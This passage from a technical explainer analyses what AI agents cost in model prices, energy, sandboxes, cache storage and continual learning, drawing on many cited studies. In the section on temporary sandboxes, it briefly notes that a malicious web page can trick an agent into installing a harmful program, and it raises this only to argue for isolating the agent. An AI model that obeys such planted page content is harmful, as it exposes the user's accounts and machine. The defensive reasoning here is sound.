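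The choice of model makes a much larger difference. The table below applies DoiT's list prices for August 2026 to one day's tokens from the recordings, charging Claude's new input at the five-minute storage rate.

| Model | Price of one day's tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $786 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $393 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $376 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $150 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $15 |

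These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens for the same work, which can be badly wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it ended up 22% more expensive. Chen and colleagues attribute such reversals to large differences in how many tokens the models use for thinking. For an agent the problem could be worse, because a weaker model may also need more steps, each of which reads the context again.

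### More calls for less improvement

The harness affects the cost too. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising the work on mathematics, online shopping, writing short programs and answering questions that need several Wikipedia pages. The simplest makes a single model call and uses no tools. The other four are ReAct, Reflexion, LLMCompiler and LATS. LLMCompiler plans tool calls in advance so that some can run at the same time, and LATS explores a tree of possible actions, with separate model calls for the branches.

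The four designs with tools made 9.2 times as many model calls on average as the simplest one, and LATS made 71 per request. Accuracy improved by less and less as computation increased. On the Wikipedia questions, Reflexion first gained 4 percentage points by running for 8.7 seconds longer. A later gain of the same size took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times as long. When Kim and colleagues raised ReAct's step limit, its accuracy eventually stopped rising, but its slowest requests kept getting slower because a few tasks used every step they were allowed.

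Extra computation sometimes reduced the total time. Adding a few worked examples lengthened the prompt but reduced the average time per request, because the agent needed fewer steps. LATS became 14.4 points more accurate and more than three minutes faster when it explored 16 branches at a time instead of one, although this put more load on the chips at any moment.

The paper's most striking result is that an agent used 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot. It comes from the following measurements on the Wikipedia questions, where the agents ran on Llama 3.1 with either 8 or 70 billion parameters:

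| Model and design | Accuracy | Time per request | Energy used by the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary chat | – | 4 s | 0.32 Wh |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.53 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.76 Wh |
| 70B, ordinary chat | – | 6 s | 2.55 Wh |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.41 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.48 Wh |

Reflexion on the larger model used 348.41 watt-hours, about 137 times the chatbot's 2.55. Kim and colleagues measured each design at its most accurate setting, where extra computation was achieving least. The chatbot answered ordinary messages from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, not the questions given to the agent. Both ran one request at a time, and most of the difference in energy arose because the agent kept eight chips occupied for 113 times as long.

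136.5 is a poor number to use for agents in general. In the same table, the small model with LATS answered 80% of the questions on a fifteenth of the energy used by the large model with Reflexion, which answered 67%. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference between 80% and 82% is a single question. The models and chips are also old (Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Nvidia A100 dates from 2020), and the contexts were only a few thousand tokens long. The pattern of shrinking gains seems more likely to carry over to current agents than the exact ratios.

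### The energy of a repaired bug

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured an agent closer to today's coding agents. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model from Alibaba, on two Nvidia Blackwell chips. The agent worked one at a time through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they measured the power drawn by the whole server.

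A task took 2,989 kilojoules on average, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The server drew 1,406 watts, which implies about 35 minutes per task. The two AI chips used only 56% of the power. Another 24% went to the ordinary processors, which run the tools and stay busy while the AI chips wait, and most of the rest went to fans and losses in the power supply. Counting only the AI chips, as Kim and colleagues do, would have left out 41–45% of this server's energy use across all the workloads. That share would differ on a machine with other processors.

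The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when it handled many chatbot conversations together. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the agent running alone, its context growing, and the chips sitting idle while tools ran. The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, and the chatbot at full load used 0.92. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, without tools or a long history, it used 29.8 joules per token. Running alone therefore accounts for a factor of about 32, and the growing context and the tools together for only about 2.

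Idle chips probably contribute little even to that factor of 2. The AI chips drew about 800 watts during model calls and 150 during tool calls, and they averaged 785 watts, so they were rarely idle. The energy per step rose as the tasks went on because the steps took longer at about the same power. Luo and colleagues suggest summarising the context to save energy, but they did not test this.

A commercial provider can run many agents on the same chips, so it should recover much of the factor of 32, but not all of it when contexts are long.

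Even without batching, electricity is a small expense. Running this server for a day uses about 34 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3.40 at an assumed 10 cents each, or 1% of the $340 estimated above. The comparison is loose because Qwen3.8-27B is probably much smaller than the models in the recordings. Still, it suggests that most of an agent's price covers chips, buildings, research and profit rather than electricity.

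### Falling prices and rising bills

In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of ability had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, as Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises. At that rate, the price falls to about 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴) in a year, a roughly thirteenfold drop.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an account in the Portuguese technology press, describes Emberson and Roodman's method. For five tests of mathematics, science and games, they looked up the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each point in time. They counted the price of all the tokens the model used, because a model that is cheap per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions,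 at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents per question.

Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Across the five tests, the price dropped by an average of 66% per quarter just after a model first reached a score and 32% per quarter two years later. One explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. In that case, the cost of producing the answers may be falling more slowly than the price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out. Developers may also have trained their models for these tests.

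None of the five tests involves a long coding session. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included software engineering in its comparison and found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten per year. If that rate applied to coding agents, work that now costs $340 a day would cost $34 to $68 a day one year from now.

Many users will spend more even as prices fall, because they change what they ask for. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or simpler reasoning about code. If all tokens cost the same, prices falling thirteenfold per year would take more than two and a half years to offset such an increase. But an agent's cached tokens are cheaper, which makes the increase in cost considerably smaller.

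Users also move to better models, and small gains in quality near the top are expensive. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave GPT-5.6 Luna 51 points on its general index, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. Sol cost $1.04 per task, about five times as much as Luna, and Fable 5 cost about three times as much as Sol. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on difficult tests has depended on more expensive models.

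The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that current methods of improving AI impose a lasting cost on every use, because the models have to compute for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disputes that the cost is lasting. Ord analysed only models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures cannot show how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards, for example when developers train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning. How much a user saves over time depends on the job. An agent that sorts a company's email may need no more ability next year than it does now, so its price should fall quickly. Someone who always gives their coding agent the newest model and harder work will save much less.

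## What must run besides the model?

The estimate of $340 for a day of continuous work covers only the model. When the agent in the login example ran a test, a computer had to store the project's files, start the test and capture the error message. If that computer is the developer's laptop, the provider pays nothing for it. An agent that works while the laptop is closed needs a computer in a data centre to do these tasks.

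### The parts and what they use

Most of this work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) notes that CPUs either run or coordinate most of an agent's external tools. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), the harness also runs on CPUs, including when it retrieves documents and validates results.

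| Part | What it does | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Builds the context, calls the model and the tools | Processor |
| Sandbox | Runs commands, tests and compilers | Processor, memory, disk |
| Browser or desktop | Loads pages, clicks, takes screenshots | Processor, memory, network |
| Web search | Queries an outside service | Network |
| Embedding model | Turns passages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning | AI chip |
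| Vector database | Stores those lists and finds the ones closest to a question | Memory |
| Scheduler | Decides which machine handles each call, and when | Processor |
| Session store | Keeps logs, files and idle KV caches | Disk, memory |

The sandbox size an agent needs depends on its work. *Beyond Energy* (2026) gave each agent in its tests 1.5 processor cores and 12 GB of memory, based on observed use. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a system for training agents to operate a graphical desktop. The system ran 1,120 desktops on 70 ordinary machines, or 16 per machine. Eight AI chips ran the model for all the desktops, and another 24 trained it.

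The scheduler needs few resources but strongly affects how well the system uses the rest. *SwarmX* (2026) reports on a new scheduler in a production cluster with several million processor cores and nearly a thousand AI chips. With it, the cluster handled up to twice as much work within the same limits on response time, and the 99th-percentile delay fell by about half.

### Ten applications and one day of real use

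In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and memory the different parts take. Their test suite, AgentSysBench, contains ten applications, ranging from simple ones, such as a program that answers questions from a set of documents, to long-running agents that write software, operate a browser or desktop, do office work or run machine-learning experiments.

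In controlled runs, Chang and colleagues sent these applications 4,641 requests, which led to 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls. They changed one thing at a time, such as the model, the number of processor cores or which parts shared a server. Because controlled runs don't include the breaks real users take mid-session, they also analysed 24 hours of records from three applications in real use: a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a search agent (141,376) and an office assistant similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw (2,386).

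In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took most of the time or about as much time as the model. The desktop took over 70% of the time in the desktop-operating agent, and experiments took 90% in the research agent. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) likewise found that the harness and tools together added about as much delay as the model calls. The research agent's experiments also needed their own AI chips, and Chang and colleagues estimate that its sandbox made up more than 99% of the cost per request.

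Changing a single setting can change which part of the system is slowest. Doubling or quadrupling the processor cores in a coding agent's sandbox made commands run faster, until the model became the main source of delay. The desktop agent's model took 7 milliseconds per output token when it served one request at a time and 30 when it served four, which made it slower than the desktop. The results for "five of the ten applications" would therefore differ on other hardware.

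Memory is hard to plan for because sandboxes need much more of it at some moments than at others. The median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 GB, but one session reached 28 GB while compiling and testing a program. A server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 1,250 sandboxes of the median size but only 35 of the largest. Since peaks rarely coincide, it makes sense for sandboxes to share memory and processors, but sharing can slow them down. Eight sandboxes that shared 128 cores took 66 seconds to install a piece of software, compared with 54 when each had 16 cores to itself.

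In the production records, the coding agent's model and tools were active for only 20% of the time between start and finish in the median session. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. The sandbox's memory and disk space stayed allocated throughout.

The provider in these records deleted KV caches after five idle minutes, so caches did not survive the longer pauses in the one-to-ten-minute range. About 59% of the sessions lost their cache at least once. Chang and colleagues estimate that recomputing these caches accounted for 31.5% of the sessions' total model cost at Anthropic's list prices. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the developers they studied could save at most 12.8% if every cache survived the pauses, so the loss seems to vary a lot with how people work.

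### Four changes to the design

Chang and colleagues tried four simple changes to see whether their findings could save time or memory.

| Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A separate service for each kind of task, so that short jobs don't wait behind long ones | Question answering from documents | 29–40% less delay |
| Embedding model and vector database on the same server | Question answering from documents | 2.8 times faster at low load, 4.5 times at high load |
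| Sandboxes moved out of memory during long model calls | Coding agent | 4.6 times less memory on average, 2.1 times less at the peak |
| Search results reused for ten minutes | Records of the search agent | 35.2% of repeated searches avoided, 19.3% less search time |

The 4.5-fold gain is relative to a fairly inefficient setup, in which every part had its own server and the network took up two thirds of the time. An operator who already keeps these two parts together would gain nothing. The question-answering program is also the simplest of the ten applications, so its results are weak evidence of how a long-running agent would behave.

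Moving idle sandboxes out of memory is the most relevant change for persistent agents. It increased the total delay by less than 0.5%. But Chang and colleagues tested it only during model calls, which are much shorter than the pauses in the production records. Longer pauses should make it more worthwhile, because saving and restoring a sandbox once would free its memory for minutes or hours.

Reusing search results works because different users ask the same things. In one day of the search agent's traffic, 27% of distinct queries occurred more than once, and these accounted for 67% of all searches. Most repeats came more than ten minutes apart, so storing results for longer would avoid more searches but return more outdated answers.

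### Processors that wait for each other

An agent's work alternates between AI chips and ordinary processors, and each often has to wait for the other. Researchers from Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin studied this in records from Microsoft's cloud and in experiments. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) reports that one workload in their experiments made 580 model calls and 552 tool calls. The ordinary processors did little for long periods between sudden bursts of work, and some AI chips were fully occupied while others stood idle.

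A server with enough processor cores for bursts of tool use leaves most of them idle the rest of the time, while one sized for average use makes agents wait. Agora, a proposed design, lends idle cores to other jobs and takes them back when tools need them. It also assigns more agents to each AI chip than the chip's memory can hold at once, and loads each agent's data before its turn.

In the researchers' own evaluation, Agora freed about a third of the AI chips, raised the models' output rate by 82% and cut the longest delays by a factor of 2.5. These are large gains for a scheduling change, but nobody seems to have reproduced them independently.

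Another idea is to move some of the harness's decisions onto the AI chip, so that work moves between processors less often. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) tested this with 32 rounds of simple decisions on a simulated workload. Keeping the decisions on the chip saved 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in total, which is negligible for an agent that spends seconds waiting for its tools.

### What to do with an idle agent's cache

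While an agent waits for a tool or a person, the provider can keep its KV cache in HBM, move it to cheaper storage, or discard it and recompute it later. The best choice depends mainly on how long the pause lasts.

In the earlier example, four H100s running Llama 3.1 70B have room for four 39 GB caches of 119,000 tokens each. Keeping an idle agent's cache in HBM lets the agent resume immediately, but it wastes a quarter of the machine's cache capacity if other sessions are waiting.

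The cheaper storage is usually the server's ordinary memory (DRAM). Each H100 can exchange about 64 GB per second with it in each direction, and each of the four chips holds a quarter of the cache. The transfer therefore takes at least

39 GB / (4 × 64 GB per second) ≈ 0.15 seconds

each way. Moving the cache out is hardly worthwhile for a pause of less than about 0.3 seconds, since the cache would have to start back before it had finished leaving.

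Discarding the cache loses no information, because the model can recompute it from the text, which is only about half a megabyte. But this recomputation, the prefill, takes nine seconds on all four chips at peak speed, about 60 times as long as loading the cache from ordinary memory. In practice the difference is smaller, because neither the chips nor the connections reach their peak speeds. In *Idleness is Relative*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe reloading a long context as several times faster than recomputing it.

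If each chip costs $2.50 an hour, recomputing the cache costs 2.5 cents. Keeping it in HBM costs $2.50 an hour if another session could use the space, so discarding it is cheaper for any pause longer than 36 seconds. Moving the cache to the server's ordinary memory would be better still, but that also fills up. According to Xia and colleagues, a typical server has eight H100s and a terabyte of ordinary memory, so the share for four chips would hold about 12 of these caches.

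Disks have much more room. At an assumed 8 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 39 GB cache costs about 10 cents a day. If the agent is idle for more than about six hours, it is cheaper to discard the cache and recompute it from the text. That threshold rises to about twelve hours if the chips reach only half their peak speed. An agent that wakes once a day might as well recompute the cache each time.

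A smaller cache makes this easier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs only 0.42 GB for the same context, so the 500 GB of memory that holds 12 Llama caches would hold almost 1,200 of DeepSeek's. However, Chang and colleagues put a single Claude Code session with a DeepSeek-V4 model at up to 11 GB. They probably used the larger Pro version, and the context may have been longer, but operators should perhaps not count on the smallest published numbers.

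### Guessing how long a pause will last

The provider doesn't know in advance how long a pause will be. Xia and colleagues examined recordings of coding agents, including 11,400 sessions from the TraceLab collection, and found pauses lasting from milliseconds to many minutes. Between 44% and 72% of pauses, depending on the recording, lasted two seconds or less. Pauses longer than two seconds made up 99% of the total waiting time.

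Short pauses tend to come together, for example while an agent reads one file after another. After a short pause, the next was also short 75–81% of the time. Xia and colleagues use this pattern in a scheduler called MORI, which ranks sessions by the share of recent time they spent waiting. It keeps the caches of the busiest sessions in HBM, moves the next group to ordinary memory and discards the rest. Under heavy load, MORI did 64% more work on average than the best existing method that also used ordinary memory.

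In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict the length of each pause from the command that caused it. They recorded Claude Code sessions in their own laboratory, where the median session lasted 36 minutes. A one-line Python program typically finished in 0.1 seconds. A type checker, which looks for a common kind of programming error, typically took 10 seconds, though the slowest checks took about three minutes. CacheWise discards the caches of the sessions with the longest predicted pauses and gives priority to sessions whose caches are still in memory.

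The group replayed the recordings on two H200s with a 32-billion-parameter model. With ten sessions or fewer, CacheWise made no difference, because all the caches fitted in HBM. With more sessions, it removed caches about half as often as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and sessions finished 2.7 to 3.5 times faster. These times exclude the time tools take, so a user would notice a smaller difference. New sessions also sometimes waited longer.

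When the system moved caches to ordinary memory instead of discarding them, CacheWise's advantage fell to a factor of 1.19 with 30 sessions. A wrong guess then requires only a transfer, not a full prefill. Good predictions therefore matter most when ordinary memory is also full, the situation MORI is designed for.

We can learn little from this about pauses that last days. Tiwari and colleagues first remove the caches of sessions that are waiting for a person. That seems right for a persistent agent too, unless a timer sets exactly when it will wake, in which case the harness could load the cache just beforehand.

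### A new sandbox for each task or a permanent computer

If an agent loses a file it spent an hour editing, the model can't rebuild it as it could a lost KV cache. The agent's installed programs and the accounts it has logged in to are also difficult to replace. *为什么 CPU 重新变得重要？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu based on a semiconductor podcast, uses recent products to illustrate two ways commercial agents handle these files, programs and logins.

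Anthropic's Claude Tag starts a sandbox for each task and removes it when the task is done. Claude Code Projects, which Anthropic redesigned in September, starts a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for every sub-task. Grok Bot, Muse and Instinct give each user a permanent computer in the cloud. Users talk to Grok Bot through an app on their own device, but the agent works on its cloud computer. If a user asks for a hotel, the agent compares prices and fills in the forms in a browser there, where it is already logged in, and it can continue after the user closes their laptop.

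A temporary sandbox uses no resources between tasks, and each task starts from a known state. Deleting the sandbox after each task also limits the damage from mistakes and attacks. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into installing a harmful program, the program is deleted with the sandbox. On a permanent computer, it could stay for months with access to all the user's accounts.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to set everything up again. In one session that Chang and colleagues recorded, installing a software package took 171 times as long as the quickest command, a small text edit. Developers can automate installation by starting every sandbox from a prepared copy. Logging in again is harder to automate because many websites require a code from the user's phone.

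Huxiu argues that a permanent computer suits personal agents because their work is continuous. An agent planning a trip may compare destinations today, wait for a hotel's reply tomorrow and change the bookings when a flight time changes. A permanent computer keeps the agent's notes and logins between these steps. A company that uses an agent to check each proposed change to its software has less need for a permanent computer, because the checks are separate and the code is already stored elsewhere.

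An agent meant to run for months should therefore have a permanent computer that is switched off most of the time. Its files and logins must persist, but it needs a processor and memory only while it works. The provider can save the machine's state to disk when the agent starts waiting and restore it when a message or timer wakes the agent. At the price assumed above, a 50 GB disk costs $4 a month, just over 1% of the $340 for one day of continuous model use. Keeping 12 GB of memory and 1.5 processor cores constantly reserved would cost considerably more than the disk. The agent can open a temporary sandbox for risky or unusually large jobs, such as running unfamiliar code or a compilation that needs 28 GB.

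Over months, some servers will also fail or need maintenance, so even a permanent computer needs regular backups on other machines. Chang and colleagues recommend backing up between the agent's steps, when its memory use is low. But restoring a backup doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere. If an agent sends an email at noon and the provider restores its computer from an 11 a.m. backup, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again. The harness should log every outside action in a separate store and check that log before repeating anything.

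## Where can an agent keep what it learns, and what works best?

A permanent computer preserves an agent's files and logins, but that alone doesn't make the agent better at its work. The agent improves only if experience changes its context, its stored notes or its weights.

### Three places for a lesson

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database contains deliberate traps, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that gets an answer wrong because of the mixed units could keep the lesson in any of the three places.

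The simplest option is to leave the failed attempt and the feedback in the context. The agent could instead save a note such as "divide electronics prices by 100", which helps only if the agent finds it again. Or a training process could make the model more likely to divide by 100 in this situation, but the same update may make it worse at something it could do before. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

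| | Past attempts in context | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How feedback gets in | The harness leaves the attempt and its result in the context | The model writes a short lesson, which the harness stores | A training process computes an update |
| When it takes effect | At the next step | When a later context includes the note | After training and loading |
| How much fits | What the context window allows | Almost anything, if the agent can find it | Hard to say; new training can damage old abilities |
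| Added to each later step | The whole record | The retrieved notes, and sometimes a search | No tokens |

Halfway through the questions, Asawa and colleagues rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of the agent's earlier lessons wrong. An agent that keeps its whole history in context then has both the old and new evidence, while one that keeps notes has to correct them and one that stores lessons in its weights needs more training. In these tests, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when the feedback contradicted them.

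A note system can be very simple. In *mem-agent* (Tekparmak and Kaya, 2025), the agent keeps linked text files, one about the user and one for each person or company the user deals with. It creates, reads, edits and deletes them with short Python commands. Tekparmak and Kaya trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use the files, and it scored 75% on a test they wrote, second only to a 235-billion-parameter model. So training can also improve how well a model keeps notes, even if everything it learns afterwards is stored in those notes.

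### Context against weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared context and weights directly. The group, from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Its 109 tasks came from four environments:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, from SWE-bench Verified
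- 21 tasks involving files in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps
- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a laboratory described in text
- 44 faulty queries for one financial database, from a collection called BIRD-Critic

The agent worked through each environment's tasks one after another, in five different random orders. For each task, it made 16 attempts in parallel, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and a grader checked them. The agent's score for the task was the share of these first attempts that succeeded. The agent learned from the attempts only after this first round, then practised the same task for one or two more rounds before moving on. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with a new one.

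To learn through context, the agent reread complete past attempts, including the grader's feedback, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. The group tried four policies for choosing these attempts, combining two rules for what to add (the best attempt from every round, or only successful ones) with two for what to do when the space was full (drop the oldest attempts, or stop adding new ones).

The agent learned through weights by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The two training methods were GRPO and SDPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the 16 attempts and makes the better ones more likely. SDPO trains the model towards the output it would give if it could also see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. The four context policies, the two training methods and their eight combinations make fourteen mechanisms.

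| Average success rate | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| The same policy with SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
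| The same policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The best context policy kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full. Even the worst of the four policies reached 43.5%, well above GRPO alone. SDPO alone did slightly worse than no learning, mainly because of its results on AppWorld.

Adding GRPO to the best policy raised the mean by only 2.2 points. The gain was 6.7 points in one of the five task orders, between 0.4 and 2.5 in three others, and slightly negative in the last, so the true average gain could easily be smaller. The evidence is stronger for the weakest policy, which stored failed attempts and stopped adding new ones when full. GRPO raised that policy's mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Training probably improves results a little when the context is good and more when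 it is poor.

Surprisingly little experience was enough to improve results. On xarray, the weakest policy had filled its space by about the fourth task and kept attempts at only three earlier bugs on average, but it still raised the success rate from 13.4% to 35.6%.

Rereading a full allowance would add almost 4 cents to every step at the Claude Opus 4.7 price for cached input. The agent offset some of this cost by taking fewer steps.

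### Faster work and skipped checks

Without memory, the agent had to find its way around the same code, apps or laboratory in every task. With past attempts in context, it searched the xarray code and surveyed the laboratory less often. On AppWorld, it almost stopped looking up how the apps' commands worked. Its attempts became shorter and it ran out of turns less often.

Some of the gain may therefore come from the turn limits, which ranged from 5 on the database to 40 on xarray and AppWorld. Mirtaheri and colleagues had cut the xarray limit from a default of 250. An agent with more turns might benefit less from already knowing the environment.

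On the database tasks, the agent also increasingly submitted its answer without running any query, even though no earlier attempt can show whether a new query returns the right rows. An app's commands, by contrast, are the same in every task, so it makes sense for the agent to reuse what it learned about them before. Past attempts give the agent examples of how to behave as well as facts, and it seems to have carried the habit of skipping familiar steps too far.

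In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between the user and three roommates. In one example, the agent with past attempts in context asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. The agent that also trained with GRPO worked out the correct $29.75 and read back the three requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

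With GRPO added to the weakest context policy, the agent still did few unnecessary lookups but checked its work more often. It reran the same test before and after changing code, read back data after its last change and inspected substances during experiments. On the database, the share of attempts that first ran a query fell, as it had with context alone, but then recovered.

GRPO may reinforce checking because attempts with a check succeed more often. SDPO restored the checks less consistently. Its training signal comes from the same model reading extra hints in its context, and Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that this may teach the same shortcuts. They have not tested either explanation by forcing the agent to check or preventing it from checking. Checking does not always help. On the last database task in one task sequence, the agents that ran queries failed along with those that didn't,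 because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions had not specified.

Weights trained alongside a memory may also depend on it. The group took the final agents from one task order and removed either the memory or the adapter. On xarray, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memory. On AppWorld, the adapter without its memory did worse than the untrained model. The agents had already practised these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about new work. Still, an agent's training may no longer help if an operator clears its memory.

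### How far the comparison carries

The agent made 32 attempts at each task, or 48 with SDPO, and a grader marked every one. An agent in real use can rarely do this. For example, it can't issue the same customer's refund 32 times. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task because it learns by comparing them. The context policies also benefited from the graded attempts, since the marks determined which ones the agent kept.

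*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a much stricter standard for continual learning. Under it, nobody tells the agent when one task ends and the next begins, nothing resets the world or undoes the agent's mistakes, and learning continues throughout. The Apple experiment meets only the last condition. Its agent learned after every round, but it was told when a new task began and always started in a fresh environment.

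The sequences were also short, and longer ones might favour updating the weights, because a context eventually fills up while training can continue. On the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context policy. In a further test, adding GRPO to context raised success by 6.4 points on 32 bugs from another Python library and by 4.3 points on 64 queries for another database, but the group ran only one task order.

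A larger model might make better use of past attempts or check its work without extra training. Training all the weights instead of an adapter might also change the results. The comparison between GRPO and SDPO is especially uncertain because GRPO made eight updates per task and SDPO only three.

### Notes written from ordinary feedback

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a learning method that needs only one attempt at a time. Their agent answers a simulated bank customer and can search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it receives feedback and writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It can search these rules in later conversations, and the model's weights never change.

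The agent went through 97 tasks four times. In one version, its only feedback was whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The comparison agent could search the policy documents but kept no notes.

| Success rate over four rounds | No notes | Success or failure only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
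| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These averages include the first round, when the agent had no notes on the task it was attempting. By the fourth round, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48.

Corrections helped most with tasks the agent could not otherwise solve. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only 5 when it was told just whether it had succeeded, probably because it still had to find the right answer itself. However, after a success, the agent that received only this verdict succeeded again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

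The experiment is much stronger evidence than the Apple study that ordinary feedback can be useful, but the learning it shows is narrower. The agent repeated the same tasks, although the simulated customer's wording varied. By the end of the first round, the store held rules from most of the other tasks, yet the agent did no better in that round than the agent without notes, so there is little sign that a lesson from one task helped with another. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the bank's tasks have little in common. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback in their test was always correct.

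One model can use notes that another model wrote. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's finished notes, and Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's. An agent could therefore keep its notes when its operator switches to a new model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained for.

### Whether a memory system beats plain replay

Notes save space, but whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. Asawa and colleagues tested whether choosing what to keep is worthwhile. Besides the database questions, their agents repaired software, monitored radio signals, studied disease outbreaks, forecast sales and played poker. In every task, earlier problems contained information that would help with later ones and that the model could not have learned in training.

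They ran each agent both with its memory and from a fresh start, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A gain of 100% would mean that experience had closed the whole gap to a perfect score. Plain replay keeps the full conversation as long as it fits. A notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE maintains a list of lessons.

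| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Plain replay | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Plain replay | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |

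Plain replay is clearly hard to beat, though Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, the notepad did better with Gemini, and the margins of error are wide, up to 9 points either way. ACE cost more than three times as much as replay for less than half the gain. The memory systems sometimes stored false generalisations or kept outdated facts.

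The best agent closed only a quarter of the gap. It learned the most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and very little in poker, disease studies and software repair.

Replay benefited from short sequences, which contained only tens of problems each. An agent that works for months will eventually have to select from its history or summarise it. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried knowledge over best when conditions changed, though it picked up new information more slowly. This is some reason to expect notes to do relatively better over long periods, but the comparison didn't test that, and it didn't include any method that changes weights.

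### Where changing the weights did better

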